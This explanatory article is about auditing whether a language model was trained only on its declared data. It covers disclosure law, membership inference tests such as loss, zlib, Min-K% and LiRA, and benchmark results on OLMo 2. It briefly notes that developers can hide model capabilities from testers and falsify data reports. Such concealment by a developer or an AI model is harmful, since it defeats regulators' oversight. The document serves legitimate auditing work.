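# Using memorization to test whether a language model was trained on its declared dataset

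## What a dataset declaration claims and what traces training leaves

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text from an enormous number of examples, called its training data. These examples shape what the model can do, but people outside the company that trained it usually know them only from the company's description. An auditor with the right access to the model can partly check that description with memorization tests, because a model tends to predict text from its training data slightly better than similar text from elsewhere.

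In a hypothetical case, a company releases the weights of a model, which are the billions of numbers that make up the trained network. It describes the model as a narrow coding assistant that completes functions, explains error messages and answers short questions. The company says it trained the model on source code, documentation and question-and-answer pairs (the declared dataset). It keeps the data private but publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data file. It also says the data contain no agent transcripts, which are logs of a model pursuing a task over several steps, including its tool calls (such as running a program or opening a web page) and their results. An auditor wants to know whether these claims are true.

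Training on agent transcripts is a direct way to teach a model to act on its own over many steps. Some researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2025, have argued that developers should build non-agentic systems instead, as a safer path. A regulator who took that advice would need a way to tell such a system from an agent. The obvious way is to test the model's behaviour, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a developer can hide a model's capabilities from outside testers, and that an auditor who knows the training data can better target an examination. They add that a developer can falsify a report of its own data, and that states building militarily significant AI may not trust each other's reports. Even a true declaration wouldn't fully settle the question, since a model trained only on code and prose may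 still manage to use tools when a user asks it to, so checking the data can supplement behavioural testing but not replace it.

### What disclosure law requires

Two laws already oblige developers to describe their training data, and neither asks them to prove the description.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including those who release their models under a free and open-source licence. A sufficiently narrow coding assistant might fall outside this category. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary should cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and providers should complete it accurately and in good faith. Providers report the amount of text only as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens (word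 fragments), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. They also state whether they trained on synthetic data, which here means the outputs of another AI model, and name the general-purpose models that produced it. The template has no field for agent transcripts, and a few hundred million tokens of them would rarely move a model from one size range to the next.

The duty has applied since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Later that month, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover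 or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, according to the European Commission notice, the AI Office's supervision will not include "checks whether specific content has been used or not". The office can penalize a provider for a missing or defective summary, but it does not plan to compare summaries with the models they describe.

California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 to any generative system that a developer offers to the Californian public, including free ones. The text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve topics for a "high-level summary", including the sources of the datasets, the number and types of data points, and the use of synthetic data. It counts fine-tuning as training. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, notes that the statute does not define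 "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism. The newsletter Popular AI, in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), says the state would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition. In practice the summaries are broad. OpenAI's sorts the data behind all its systems into groups such as public material, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The synthetic data group could include a large collection of agent transcripts without anyone outside the company noticing.

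xAI is challenging the Californian law on free-speech grounds. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and an appeals panel "appeared skeptical" of xAI's case at a hearing in November (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had published no decision by 28 November, so the law still stands. Europe is discussing stricter rules, and a European Commission consultation on copyright raised the possibility of record-keeping duties and independent audits. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) describes these as options rather than the Commission's preferred course.

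### Inclusion and exclusivity

In its declaration, the company makes two claims about training. The first, inclusion, is that it used all the declared data. The second, exclusivity, is that it used no other data. If D is the set of declared records and T is the set of records used in training, inclusion means that D is a subset of T, and exclusivity means that T is a subset of D. The declaration is true only if both claims hold, which makes D and T the same set.

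Suppose only ten records exist. Records 1 to 8 are code and documentation, and records 9 and 10 are agent transcripts. The company declares that it trained its model on exactly records 1 to 8.

| Records the company trained on | Inclusion | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | true | true |
| 1–10 | true | false |
| 1–6 | false | true |
| 1–6, 9 and 10 | false | false |

A company might have reason to make either claim falsely. It could declare safety data it never used, to look responsible, which would make the inclusion claim false. It could also train on data that a rule forbids and leave it out of the declaration, which would make the exclusivity claim false. The auditor of the coding assistant cares mostly about the second kind of lie. If the company hands over the declared dataset, the auditor can read it to see whether it contains agent transcripts, but the answer applies to the model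 only if exclusivity holds. Tests on records 1 to 8 cannot establish exclusivity, because a model trained on records 1 to 10 would pass them too.

Exclusivity is also stricter than the auditor needs. A single undeclared encyclopedia article would make it false, even though the article would teach the model nothing about acting as an agent. The auditor only needs to rule out undeclared data of a particular kind, in an amount large enough to matter.

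Publishing the hash commits the company to one specific file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string (64 characters for SHA-256, a common choice). The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a string. If the company later gives the auditor an edited file, the strings won't match. The hash doesn't show that the company trained on the declared file. If it is published only on release day, it doesn't even show that the file existed in that form when training began, because the company could have edited the dataset just before release.

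### How training uses the data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Given the code `import numpy as`, a good model puts most of the probability on `np`. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.1 gives about 2.3. The loss on a whole record is the average over its tokens, so a low loss means that the model predicted the record well. Training consists of many steps, and at each one the software computes the loss on a batch of records and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

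Developers usually train in stages. Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text, often trillions of tokens from the web, books and code repositories. Mid-training continues in the same way on a smaller, more selective mixture, such as one with more code or long documents. Post-training then turns a model that continues text into one that does what users want. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. In preference tuning, it learns from comparisons between a better and a worse response. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

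Agent transcripts can enter at any of these stages, and RL makes it unclear what counts as the dataset. If the company had its coding assistant practise on tasks with a terminal and a file system, each attempt would be an agent transcript, but the hashed file might hold only the task descriptions. The claim "the data contain no agent transcripts" would then be true of the file but misleading about the training. A declaration worth testing has to cover both the text the company collected before training and the text the model generated during it.

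### What memorization means

In everyday use, a model has memorized a text if it can recite it. For an audit a different definition works better, one that compares two models:

memorization of a record = average loss on it when training left it out − average loss on it when training included it

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey, uses the term counterfactual memorization for the improvement in a model's predictions on a record that comes from having that record in the training data. As an invented example, suppose a model that picks at random among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 on a Python function. After training on a large amount of other code, but not this function, its loss on the function is 1.20. If the training data also includes the function, the loss is 1.12. The fall from 10.8 to 1.20 is generalization, because the model learned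 general patterns from other code. The remaining 0.08 is memorization, and it makes each token of the function about 8% more probable on average. Auditing is difficult because the trace of one record is small compared with everything else the model has learned.

Researchers test for recitation by giving the model the beginning of a training record and checking whether it produces the rest word for word, or nearly so. A model can fail this test even if training on the record lowered its loss on that record. Most records that leave any trace leave only this weaker kind. A model can also pass without having trained on the record. For example, it can continue a list of numbers if it has learned to count. Some researchers therefore also test a model that did not train on the record. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, Pappu and co-workers count a record as memorized only if a model that trained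 on it comes close to reproducing it and a model that did not train on it fails to.

The size of the trace varies. Larger models memorize more, and so do models trained on repeated data. In one experiment that the survey reports, models generated ten times as many memorized tokens when the developers left duplicates in the data. Models also tend to forget records from early in training unless those records appear again later.

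The counterfactual definition is hard to apply because it needs a second model. Retraining a large model once for every record would take too much compute, so researchers train a handful of models that each leave out a whole block of data. Even that would take a lot of compute for an auditor who has only a single released model. Choi and colleagues instead take the average loss on comparable records that the developer kept out of training and subtract the loss on the record in question. This is easy to compute, but a record can score high either because the model memorized it or because its text is easy to predict. Suppose the average held-out loss is 1.20 and a file containing only a standard software licence has a loss of 0.10. The file scores 1.10, which is very high, even if the developer never trained on that copy, because thousands of other files contain the same words. Much of the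 work on these tests consists of attempts to correct for how predictable a record is.

### Reading a test result

Every test is statistical because training on a record leaves only a small trace, and a model can also predict an easy record well without having trained on it. Each test starts with a null hypothesis, the default assumption that the model did not train on the record, and checks whether the data contradict it.

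Suppose a test gives each record a score, which is higher when the model predicts the record suspiciously well. A researcher evaluates the test on records whose membership in the training data is known. Nine non-members score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, and four members score 35, 55, 85 and 95.

If the researcher labels every record that scores above 80 as "used", one of the nine non-members is wrongly included, so the false positive rate is about 11%. Two of the four members also score above 80, so the test's power, the chance that it detects a record used in training, is 50%. A higher threshold would lower both figures. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random member outscores a random non-member. The member scores higher in 25 of the 36 possible member and non-member pairs, so the AUC is 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a useless test.

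Suppose a new record scores 95. The p-value is the probability of a score at least that high if the null hypothesis is true. If the record were a non-member like the other nine, each of the ten would be equally likely to score highest, so the p-value is 1 in 10. It is not the probability that the company left the record out, which also depends on how plausible it was before the test that the company had used the record.

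A false positive on declared records makes a company's false claim to have used them look true, while a false positive on undeclared agent transcripts leads the auditor to accuse an honest company. Larger searches produce more false positives. A test with a false positive rate of 1%, run on 10,000 candidate transcripts, will flag about 100 of them in a model that trained on none. For both kinds of data, a negative result from a test with little power is almost no evidence that the model didn't train on them.

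### What the auditor can get at

Which tests an auditor can run depends on access. The main levels are these, and an auditor may have some of them without the others:

1. Text outputs. The auditor can send prompts and read the replies, which is enough to look for recitation.
2. Token probabilities. With these the auditor can compute the loss on any text in hand, and most tests of memorization start from the loss.
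3. Weights. The auditor can run the model privately and without limits, inspect its internal workings, and train copies of it further to see how they respond.
4. Declared data. The auditor can confirm that the file matches the commitment, read it, and test its records against the model.
5. Checkpoints. The auditor can watch the loss on a record before and after the step at which the company says it trained on that record. Because the record is equally easy at both moments, much of the easiness cancels out.

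Checkpoints are also used in proof-of-training-data, a protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer discloses its data, code and checkpoints to the verifier, who keeps them secret.

For the coding assistant, the public release provides the first three levels to anyone with enough computing power. The other two depend on the company. Until it hands over the file, the auditor has only a fingerprint of the data, and computing a loss requires the data itself.

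## Membership inference: was this one record used?

A membership inference test estimates whether a given record was in a model's training data. Researchers usually call these tests attacks because they first studied them as a threat to privacy. For example, anyone who can show that a clinic trained a model on a particular person's notes has learned that the person was a patient there. An auditor can use the same test to check a company's account of its training data. For the coding assistant, the record might be a file from the declared dataset or an agent transcript that the company says it never used.

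Each test computes a score s(x; M) from the record x and the model M and labels the record a member if the score reaches a threshold λ. Raising λ reduces false positives but also reduces power, so most research has gone into finding a better score.

### Loss, zlib and Min-K%

The simplest score is the loss, where a low value suggests membership. Later scores correct for how predictable the text is by comparing the loss with a baseline. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) groups these scores by the type of baseline, which can be a property of the text, an altered copy of it, another model, or the context before it.

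Take the code comment "Never restart the billing server on a Tuesday". Suppose that each word is one token and that the model gives the words these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| restart | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| billing | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| server | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| on | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| a | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Tuesday | 0.10 | 2.30 |

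The average loss is 1.96. Suppose the auditor also tests a log-file line containing only the word "error" eight times. The model gives the first "error" a probability of 0.01, the second 0.2 and the other six 0.9 each (also invented), for an average loss of 0.86. Judged by plain loss, the log line looks much more like training data than the comment does, but its loss is low only because any decent model can continue a repeated word.

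The zlib score divides a record's average loss by its length after compression with zlib, a widely used compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so a short compressed length suggests that the text is easy to predict. The comment compresses to about 50 bytes and the log line to about 17, so their scores are 1.96 / 50, or about 0.04, and 0.86 / 17, or about 0.05. The comment now has the lower score and looks more like a member. The comparison is fair only between records of similar length, because the compressed length grows with the record and the average loss does not.

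Min-K% averages the loss over only the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. The idea is that unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that training on the text raises them. With K set to 25, two of the eight tokens in each record count. In the comment these are "billing" and "Never", with an average loss of 3.45, and in the log line they are the first two tokens, with an average of 3.11. The log line's six easy repetitions no longer count, so the gap between the two records shrinks from 1.10 to about 0.35.

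Min-K% can also make the effect of training easier to detect. Suppose training on the comment raised the model's probability for "billing" from 0.01 to 0.02 and left every other word's probability unchanged. Training would then have lowered the plain loss by 0.09 and the Min-K% score by 0.35. But because the Min-K% score depends on only two words, it also changes more when one of them is unusual for reasons unrelated to training.

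### Comparison with other models

A reference model gives a more direct measure of how easy a record is to predict. The tester computes the record's loss under the model being tested (the target) and under the reference model, then subtracts the reference loss from the target loss. The reference is often a smaller model from the same family, because smaller models memorize less. Suppose a smaller model has a loss of 2.30 on the comment and 0.90 on the log line. The differences are −0.34 and −0.04, so the target is unusually good at predicting the comment and no better than expected at predicting the log line.

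The comparison works best if the reference model differs from the target only in not having trained on the record. Such a reference is hard to find for public code, because another company's coding model may well have trained on the same file, and then much of the effect of that training cancels out. The reference may also have learned less about billing systems, which would produce a gap between the models even if neither had trained on the comment.

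The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) deals with both problems by training the reference models specially. It works as follows:

1. The tester collects a pool of records and trains many reference models, each on a random half of the pool. About half of the models have then trained on any given record.
2. The tester computes the loss on the record under every reference model. This gives one group of losses from models that trained on it and another from models that did not.
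3. The tester fits a probability curve, typically a bell curve, to each group.
4. The tester computes the target's loss on the record and divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. A ratio well above 1 suggests membership.

Suppose the comment has an average loss of 1.95 under models that trained on it and 2.15 under models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. The target's loss of 1.96 is then about six times as likely under the curve for models that trained on the comment. If the averages were 1.95 and 1.98 instead, the ratio would be 1.02, which is almost no evidence either way. The difference between the two averages is the record's memorization, as defined in the previous section. LiRA compares that difference with the random variation between training runs, which no score design can remove.

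To use this method, the tester has to know the target's architecture and training setup, and then train dozens of models like it. Because this takes so much computation, most researchers who study large language models have used the scores that require less.

### Near-chance results on large models

The scores that take less compute did badly in the first careful tests on large models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five standard tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' training data was the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, so the researchers knew which records were members. In most settings the AUC was close to 0.5.

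They gave two reasons. First, developers train large models on enormous datasets and go through the data only about once, so each record has little chance to leave a trace. Second, the boundary between members and non-members is fuzzy. People quote, copy and reuse text, so a record that was never in the training data may share most of its wording with records that were.

The second problem is partly that "non-member" is hard to define, because a record outside the training data can share much of its text with records inside it. Duan and colleagues removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data, but, as Shi and colleagues point out, the filter removed a record only if more than 80% of its 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive tokens) also appeared there. The remaining non-members still shared over 30% of their 13-grams with the training data in every domain measured. Code has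 the same problem, because programmers copy functions from one project to another. If the company trained on a copy of a file but not on the file itself, the file is correctly labeled a non-member, but the model has still learned from nearly all of its text.

### Differences that have nothing to do with membership

Other researchers had reported much better results, with AUCs around 0.8. Many of those results came from a flaw in how they chose the members and non-members.

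Researchers often don't know exactly what is in a model's training data, but they know roughly when the developer collected it. Several benchmarks therefore use old text as members and new text as non-members. WikiMIA, for example, uses Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 as members and articles about events after 2023 as non-members. But newer articles mention people, products and events that could not have appeared in the training data, so the model's loss on them is higher even if it memorized nothing. With this kind of mismatch, called a distribution shift, a high AUC may only mean that the test separates old text from new.

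A researcher can check for this problem with a blind classifier, a simple program that has no access to the language model and so cannot detect memorization. The researcher trains it on some records labeled as members or non-members, and it learns which words are more common in each group. It then labels the remaining records from their words alone. If it reaches an AUC of 0.8, a membership test's AUC of 0.8 on the same records is not evidence that the test detects memorization. Das and co-workers found that blind classifiers beat the published membership tests.

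Members and non-members can differ in more than date. One benchmark took records from early in a model's training as members and records from much later in training as non-members, and matched the two groups by meaning. Texts matched this way can still differ in wording, and most of these tests respond to exact wording.

An auditor could make the same mistake with the coding assistant. Suppose the declared dataset consists of files from 2024, and the auditor uses files from 2026 as known non-members. The newer files call functions from libraries that did not exist in 2024, so any model from that time would predict them worse. The declared files would look like members even if the company had never trained on them, and the auditor would wrongly confirm the declaration. A fairer comparison would use files that the company set aside at random from the same collection before training.

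### LiRA at scale

Tests that use little compute had done poorly, either because they were too crude or because the traces were too small. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, ran LiRA on a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 models on text from C4, a large collection of web text. The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The largest experiment used over 50 million records per model, compared with fewer than 100,000 in earlier work with strong tests.

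Most experiments used 128 reference models, half of which had trained on any given record. Using more would have made little difference, since doubling the number of models that had trained on the record from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

The researchers first trained models in a fairly typical way, with about 20 tokens per parameter and one pass through the data. LiRA did better than chance on every model. Its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and its lowest was 0.547, for one with 489 million. The AUC for the largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, was 0.553. Larger models were more vulnerable to the attack when the dataset stayed the same size, but not when it grew along with the model.

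LiRA reached higher AUCs when Hayes and colleagues repeated the training data or used less of it. On a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. On a model with 140 million parameters, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. In another experiment with a model of the same size, the AUC after one pass was 0.678 instead of 0.573. Hayes and colleagues attribute this difference to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. An auditor who did not know the learning rate would struggle to predict how well the test should work.

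LiRA's results for single records were worse than the AUCs suggest. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the records, and Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA's decision on a record often depended on them. If a developer trained the same model on the same data in a different order, the test could produce the opposite result. For many records, the decision was statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. An auditor has only the released model, which comes from one set of random choices.

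Even LiRA's highest scores were often wrong. Of the 1,000 records it scored highest for the model with 140 million parameters, 713 were members, compared with about 500 in a random selection. It would therefore be unwise to treat a high score as proof that a company used a particular file. An AUC can't show whether a particular file was used either, because it measures performance across many records.

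The researchers also checked whether the model could reproduce the 713 members. For each one, they gave it the first 50 tokens and computed how likely it was to produce the next 50. The easiest record to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An auditor who looked only for reproduction would therefore have found nothing, even though LiRA could detect weak traces of training. LiRA did better on longer records and on those used late in training.

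Because LiRA is one of the strongest tests available, Hayes and colleagues treat its results as an upper limit on how well tests that need less compute can do in the same setting. The limit applies to ordinary web text that a fairly small model has seen once. More recent experiments on larger models show that other data can be easier to detect.

### OLMo-Detect: matched records from every stage

Shi and colleagues published OLMo-Detect, the most careful comparison so far, in October 2026. They built it on OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI's family of models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The institute has published the data from all three training stages, so the researchers could check whether a record was a member instead of guessing from its date.

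For each of nine kinds of data, the researchers first looked for non-members, which were records from the same source that the institute had set aside for testing or left out because it needed only part of the collection. Some of these records were of lower quality, which could have made them easy to tell apart from members. For example, the institute had kept only Stack Exchange questions with at least three votes and answers with at least five. In such cases, the researchers took non-members from just below the cut-off and members from just above it. They also discarded any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-grams with the training data. The remaining non-members had an average overlap of 5.3%.

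A search program then picked a set of members from the training data with nearly the same word frequencies and length as the non-members and, where the records had dates, the same spread of dates. The academic papers in the two groups, for instance, have average dates one day apart. Each group contains about 217,000 tokens. Finally, the researchers ran a blind classifier on every kind of data, and its AUC was always within 0.02 of 0.5.

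They ran 18 tests on these records. Fifteen need no labelled examples, including plain loss, zlib and Min-K%. The other three are trained on records whose membership the tester already knows. Averaged over all stages and model sizes, zlib's AUC of 0.68 was the highest of the fifteen. Min-K% had 0.66 and plain loss 0.65, and the average of all fifteen was 0.58. Newer and more elaborate tests did no better than zlib, which dates from 2021. Two tests that prompt the model instead of measuring probabilities scored only 0.49.

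Labelled examples hardly helped. The best of the three tests that use them also scored 0.68 when trained on the same kind of data it was tested on, but 0.61 when trained on other kinds. An auditor who trained such a test on public code and then used it on private chat logs should expect a similar drop.

None of the 18 tests compares the target with a separately trained reference model, so a test like LiRA, which does, might do better than 0.68. But running LiRA on the largest OLMo 2 model with as many reference models as Hayes and colleagues used would require training 128 models with 32 billion parameters each.

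### Results by data, stage and size

Results differ widely between kinds of data, which the averages don't show. The table gives the average AUC of the eight tests that reached at least 0.60 overall, across all four model sizes.

| Stage | Data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web pages | 0.62 |
| Pre-training | Academic papers | 0.50 |
| Pre-training | Web pages about mathematics | 0.57 |
| Pre-training | Python code | 0.59 |
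| Pre-training | Java code | 0.64 |
| Mid-training | GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.88 |
| Mid-training | Math Stack Exchange | 0.61 |
| Mid-training | Stack Overflow | 0.61 |
| Post-training, SFT | Aya (instructions in many languages) | 0.59 |
| Post-training, SFT | WildChat (conversations with a chatbot) | 0.62 |
| Post-training, preference tuning | Preference data based on WildChat | 0.50 |
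| Post-training, RL | GSM8K with worked examples | 0.90 |
| Post-training, RL | MATH (competition problems) with worked examples | 0.74 |

Shi and colleagues show that the eight tests score highest on mid-training mostly because of three purpose-built mathematics datasets. The tests average 0.58 for pre-training, 0.75 for mid-training and 0.65 for post-training. Without those three datasets, the averages are 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55, respectively. Mathematics as a subject isn't the reason, because the tests did no better on forum posts and web pages about mathematics than on other text.

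Repetition alone does not explain the pattern either. The web pages appear in the training data nine times each on average and the MATH problems 1.5 times, yet the AUC is higher for the MATH problems (0.74, compared with 0.62 for the web pages).

The AUC of 0.90 for GSM8K in RL may partly reflect mid-training, when the institute had already trained OLMo 2 on the same problems. Shi and colleagues count 1.25 appearances per problem in the RL version, but this appears to include only passes through the data during RL. The result shows that the tests can detect these problems in the finished model, but not that RL made them detectable.

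The results on code matter most for the coding assistant, and they are weak. The AUC of 0.64 for Java is also based on only 56 members and 56 non-members. An auditor who tested a single declared source file would learn very little about whether the company had used it, although dataset inference can combine weak signals from many files.

Detection improved with model size, but by less and less. The average AUC of the fifteen tests that need no labels was 0.56 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.58 for 7 billion, 0.60 for 13 billion and 0.61 for 32 billion. Between the two largest models, the AUC of Zlib rose slightly more, from 0.70 to 0.72, while that of the best test with labels fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Shi and colleagues describe this as a plateau. Four models are too few to show what would happen at ten times the size, but the results give no reason to expect detection to become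 easy as models grow.

The researchers repeated some tests on other models whose data they could check. On OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, five of the better tests detected GSM8K members almost perfectly, with AUCs between 0.95 and 1.00. On three small models, SmolLM2 and two from other developers' DCLM project, the AUCs for web text stayed between 0.51 and 0.64. The contrast between the mathematics problems and ordinary text is therefore not limited to OLMo 2.

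### Sensitivity to how the records are chosen

A second version of OLMo-Detect shows how much the careful matching matters. For seven of the nine kinds of data, Shi and colleagues kept the same non-members but picked new members at random, matching only the number of records and tokens. They used the same models and tests.

Every test they checked gave a significantly different AUC on at least three of the seven kinds of data. The largest change for a single test was 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of plain loss by 0.29 and lowered that of zlib by 0.31. A mismatch can hide a real trace as well as create a false one, so an auditor can't correct for it by assuming that every reported AUC is too high.

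Some tests can fail even on matched records. ReCaLL, for example, puts a known non-member before the record and measures how much this disrupts the model's predictions, assuming the disruption is greater for members. On GSM8K its AUC was 0.10, meaning it usually ranked non-members above members. All GSM8K problems have the same rigid format, so the extra problem served as an example for the model to follow and improved its predictions for members. Agent transcripts often repeat the same kinds of tool call in a rigid format, so ReCaLL might fail on them in the same way.

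OLMo-Detect contains no agent transcripts, so it can't be used to measure how well any of the tests would work on them. Its post-training records are chatbot conversations, multilingual instructions, preference data and mathematics problems. The RL records contain the problems the institute gave the model but not the model's attempts to solve them, which is where any agent transcripts would be. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data includes one related collection, NuminaMath-TIR, in which the solutions to mathematics problems use code as a tool. However, the institute used all 64,312 records in that collection, which left no non-members from the same source for a fair comparison.

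## When a positive result counts as evidence

Suppose an auditor runs a membership test on one of the coding assistant's declared files, and the file scores very high. To treat the score as evidence, the auditor has to know how often the file would score that high in a model that had never trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can know this for large commercial models. The paper considers a writer or publisher who wants to convince a judge that a company trained on their work. An auditor has the same difficulty, but a regulator, unlike a publisher, can set rules before training starts.

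### The false-positive argument

The argument has four premises:

1. To prove that a company trained on a record, the accuser needs a test with a known, low false positive rate.
2. That rate has to come from models trained without the record. It is the share of them in which the test would still give a positive result.
3. Outsiders can't get such models. The company keeps its data and methods secret, and training another large model costs too much.
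4. Testing the existing model on other records, ones the company is known not to have used, is no substitute, because those records differ from the one in dispute.

If all four hold, no membership score proves that the company used the record, however high it is.

The second premise is easy to miss because researchers usually estimate the false positive rate by running a test on many non-members in a single model. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of how this can go wrong. Suppose models that never trained on the disputed record have a loss of either 0 or 1 on it, with equal probability, depending on chance events during training. Their loss on every other unused record is always 1. A test that labels a record as a member when its loss is below 0.5 will produce no false positives among the other unused records, but it will wrongly flag the disputed record in half of these models.

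The fourth premise rests on the failures of the substitutes researchers have tried. Text written after the company collected its data differs from that data in topic and vocabulary, as the benchmarks based on dates showed. Some researchers reduce these differences by comparing papers from the month before a model's cut-off date with papers from the month after. But this works only for text from around that month. If the company downloaded its papers a year before the cut-off, it can't have used any of the papers in the comparison.

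Others have proposed comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts. But editing may make the final version easier to predict, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so the books could just as well have been about Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still predict the "Harry Potter" version better, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the company had trained on the books.

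### Similar records that the model never saw

An earlier paper, *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022), found a related problem in experiments. It describes a hypothetical trial in which an auditor lists images that a company supposedly trained on. The company then collects similar images that it certainly did not use and shows that the auditor's test flags many of those too.

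To see if this defence would work, Rezaei and Liu trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, and looked for similar pictures in another public collection. In one classifier, LiRA's false positive rate was 0.034% on ordinary unused images and about 1.1%, or 32 times higher, on the lookalikes. For another test, the rate was more than 1,800 times higher on the lookalikes. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar records that the model has memorized, but can't reliably show which of them the company used. They compare this to forensic firearm matching, where the error rate rose from 0.02% to 1.5% once the right gun was no longer always among the options.

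The exact figures may not apply to language models, but code has many near-duplicates, such as older versions of the same file, so an auditor who wants to confirm that the company used one particular version should expect false positives. The problem is smaller for agent transcripts. If the test flags a transcript because the company trained on similar ones, the auditor is still right that the company used agent transcripts, even though it didn't use that one. The result is misleading only if the similar text was in the declared data, for example in documentation that shows terminal sessions.

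### Which premises hold in an audit

An auditor needs a known false positive rate as much as a publisher does, so the first two premises still hold. The third is weaker because an auditor who has the company's full dataset and code could in principle train new models, although for a large model this would still cost nearly as much as training the original.

Retraining would help more with testing exclusivity than inclusion. The exclusivity claim, that the company used only the declared data, specifies exactly what the model should have trained on. The auditor could train a few models on that data and test each on agent transcripts. If the released model predicted the transcripts far better than any of these models did, the company must have trained on something else or misdescribed its methods. The auditor has no such baseline for inclusion, because if the company left out some of the declared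 files, the auditor doesn't know what it used in their place.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on where the non-members come from. In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reply to the argument with a method that selects a set of records while limiting the expected share of false identifications in it. Each record gets a p-value from its rank among known non-members, and a standard statistical procedure determines how many records to select. On WikiMIA, the share of false identifications was 4.94%, against a target of 5%.

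But the guarantee assumes that the known non-members resemble the tested records that weren't used in training. On WikiMIA they do, because all the non-members are recent articles. The result doesn't show what would happen with an old article that the developer had left out, which is the case a court would care about. Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests where the tester controls which data are used for training and which are held out. A regulator could arrange this by requiring a random split before training.

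### Held-out data chosen at random

Suppose the regulator takes six similar files from the company's collection and randomly chooses three for the declared dataset. The company must keep the other three out of training. After the model is released, the auditor computes its loss on all six.

There are 20 ways to choose three files out of six. If the company trained on none of them, the draw had no influence on the model, and all 20 choices were equally likely. The probability that the three declared files happen to have the three lowest losses is then 1 in 20, or 0.05. With ten files in each group, it is 1 in 184,756. Statisticians call the two groups exchangeable, meaning that swapping files between them would not change the probabilities. This holds even if the files differ a lot in difficulty, because the draw is equally likely to put the easy ones in either group. *Blackbox Model Provenance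 via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) shows that a random training order can also provide exact p-values.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) randomized which documents went into a real training run. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly academic papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts, matching the two documents in each pair for source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which one went into the mid-training data of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They then compared their model with the Allen Institute's own, which had trained on the same data without the inserted documents.

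Their main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted once into the training data. On average, training lowered the loss on the inserted document by 0.022 more than on its partner, and the difference was in this direction in 85% of pairs.

The loss also fell on documents left out of training, by 0.042 for academic papers, which made up most of the inserted text. Training on a paper lowered its loss by only a further 0.023. When the researchers compared 13 unused papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Thirteen properly matched pairs were enough to detect real use 80% of the time at a false positive rate of 5%.

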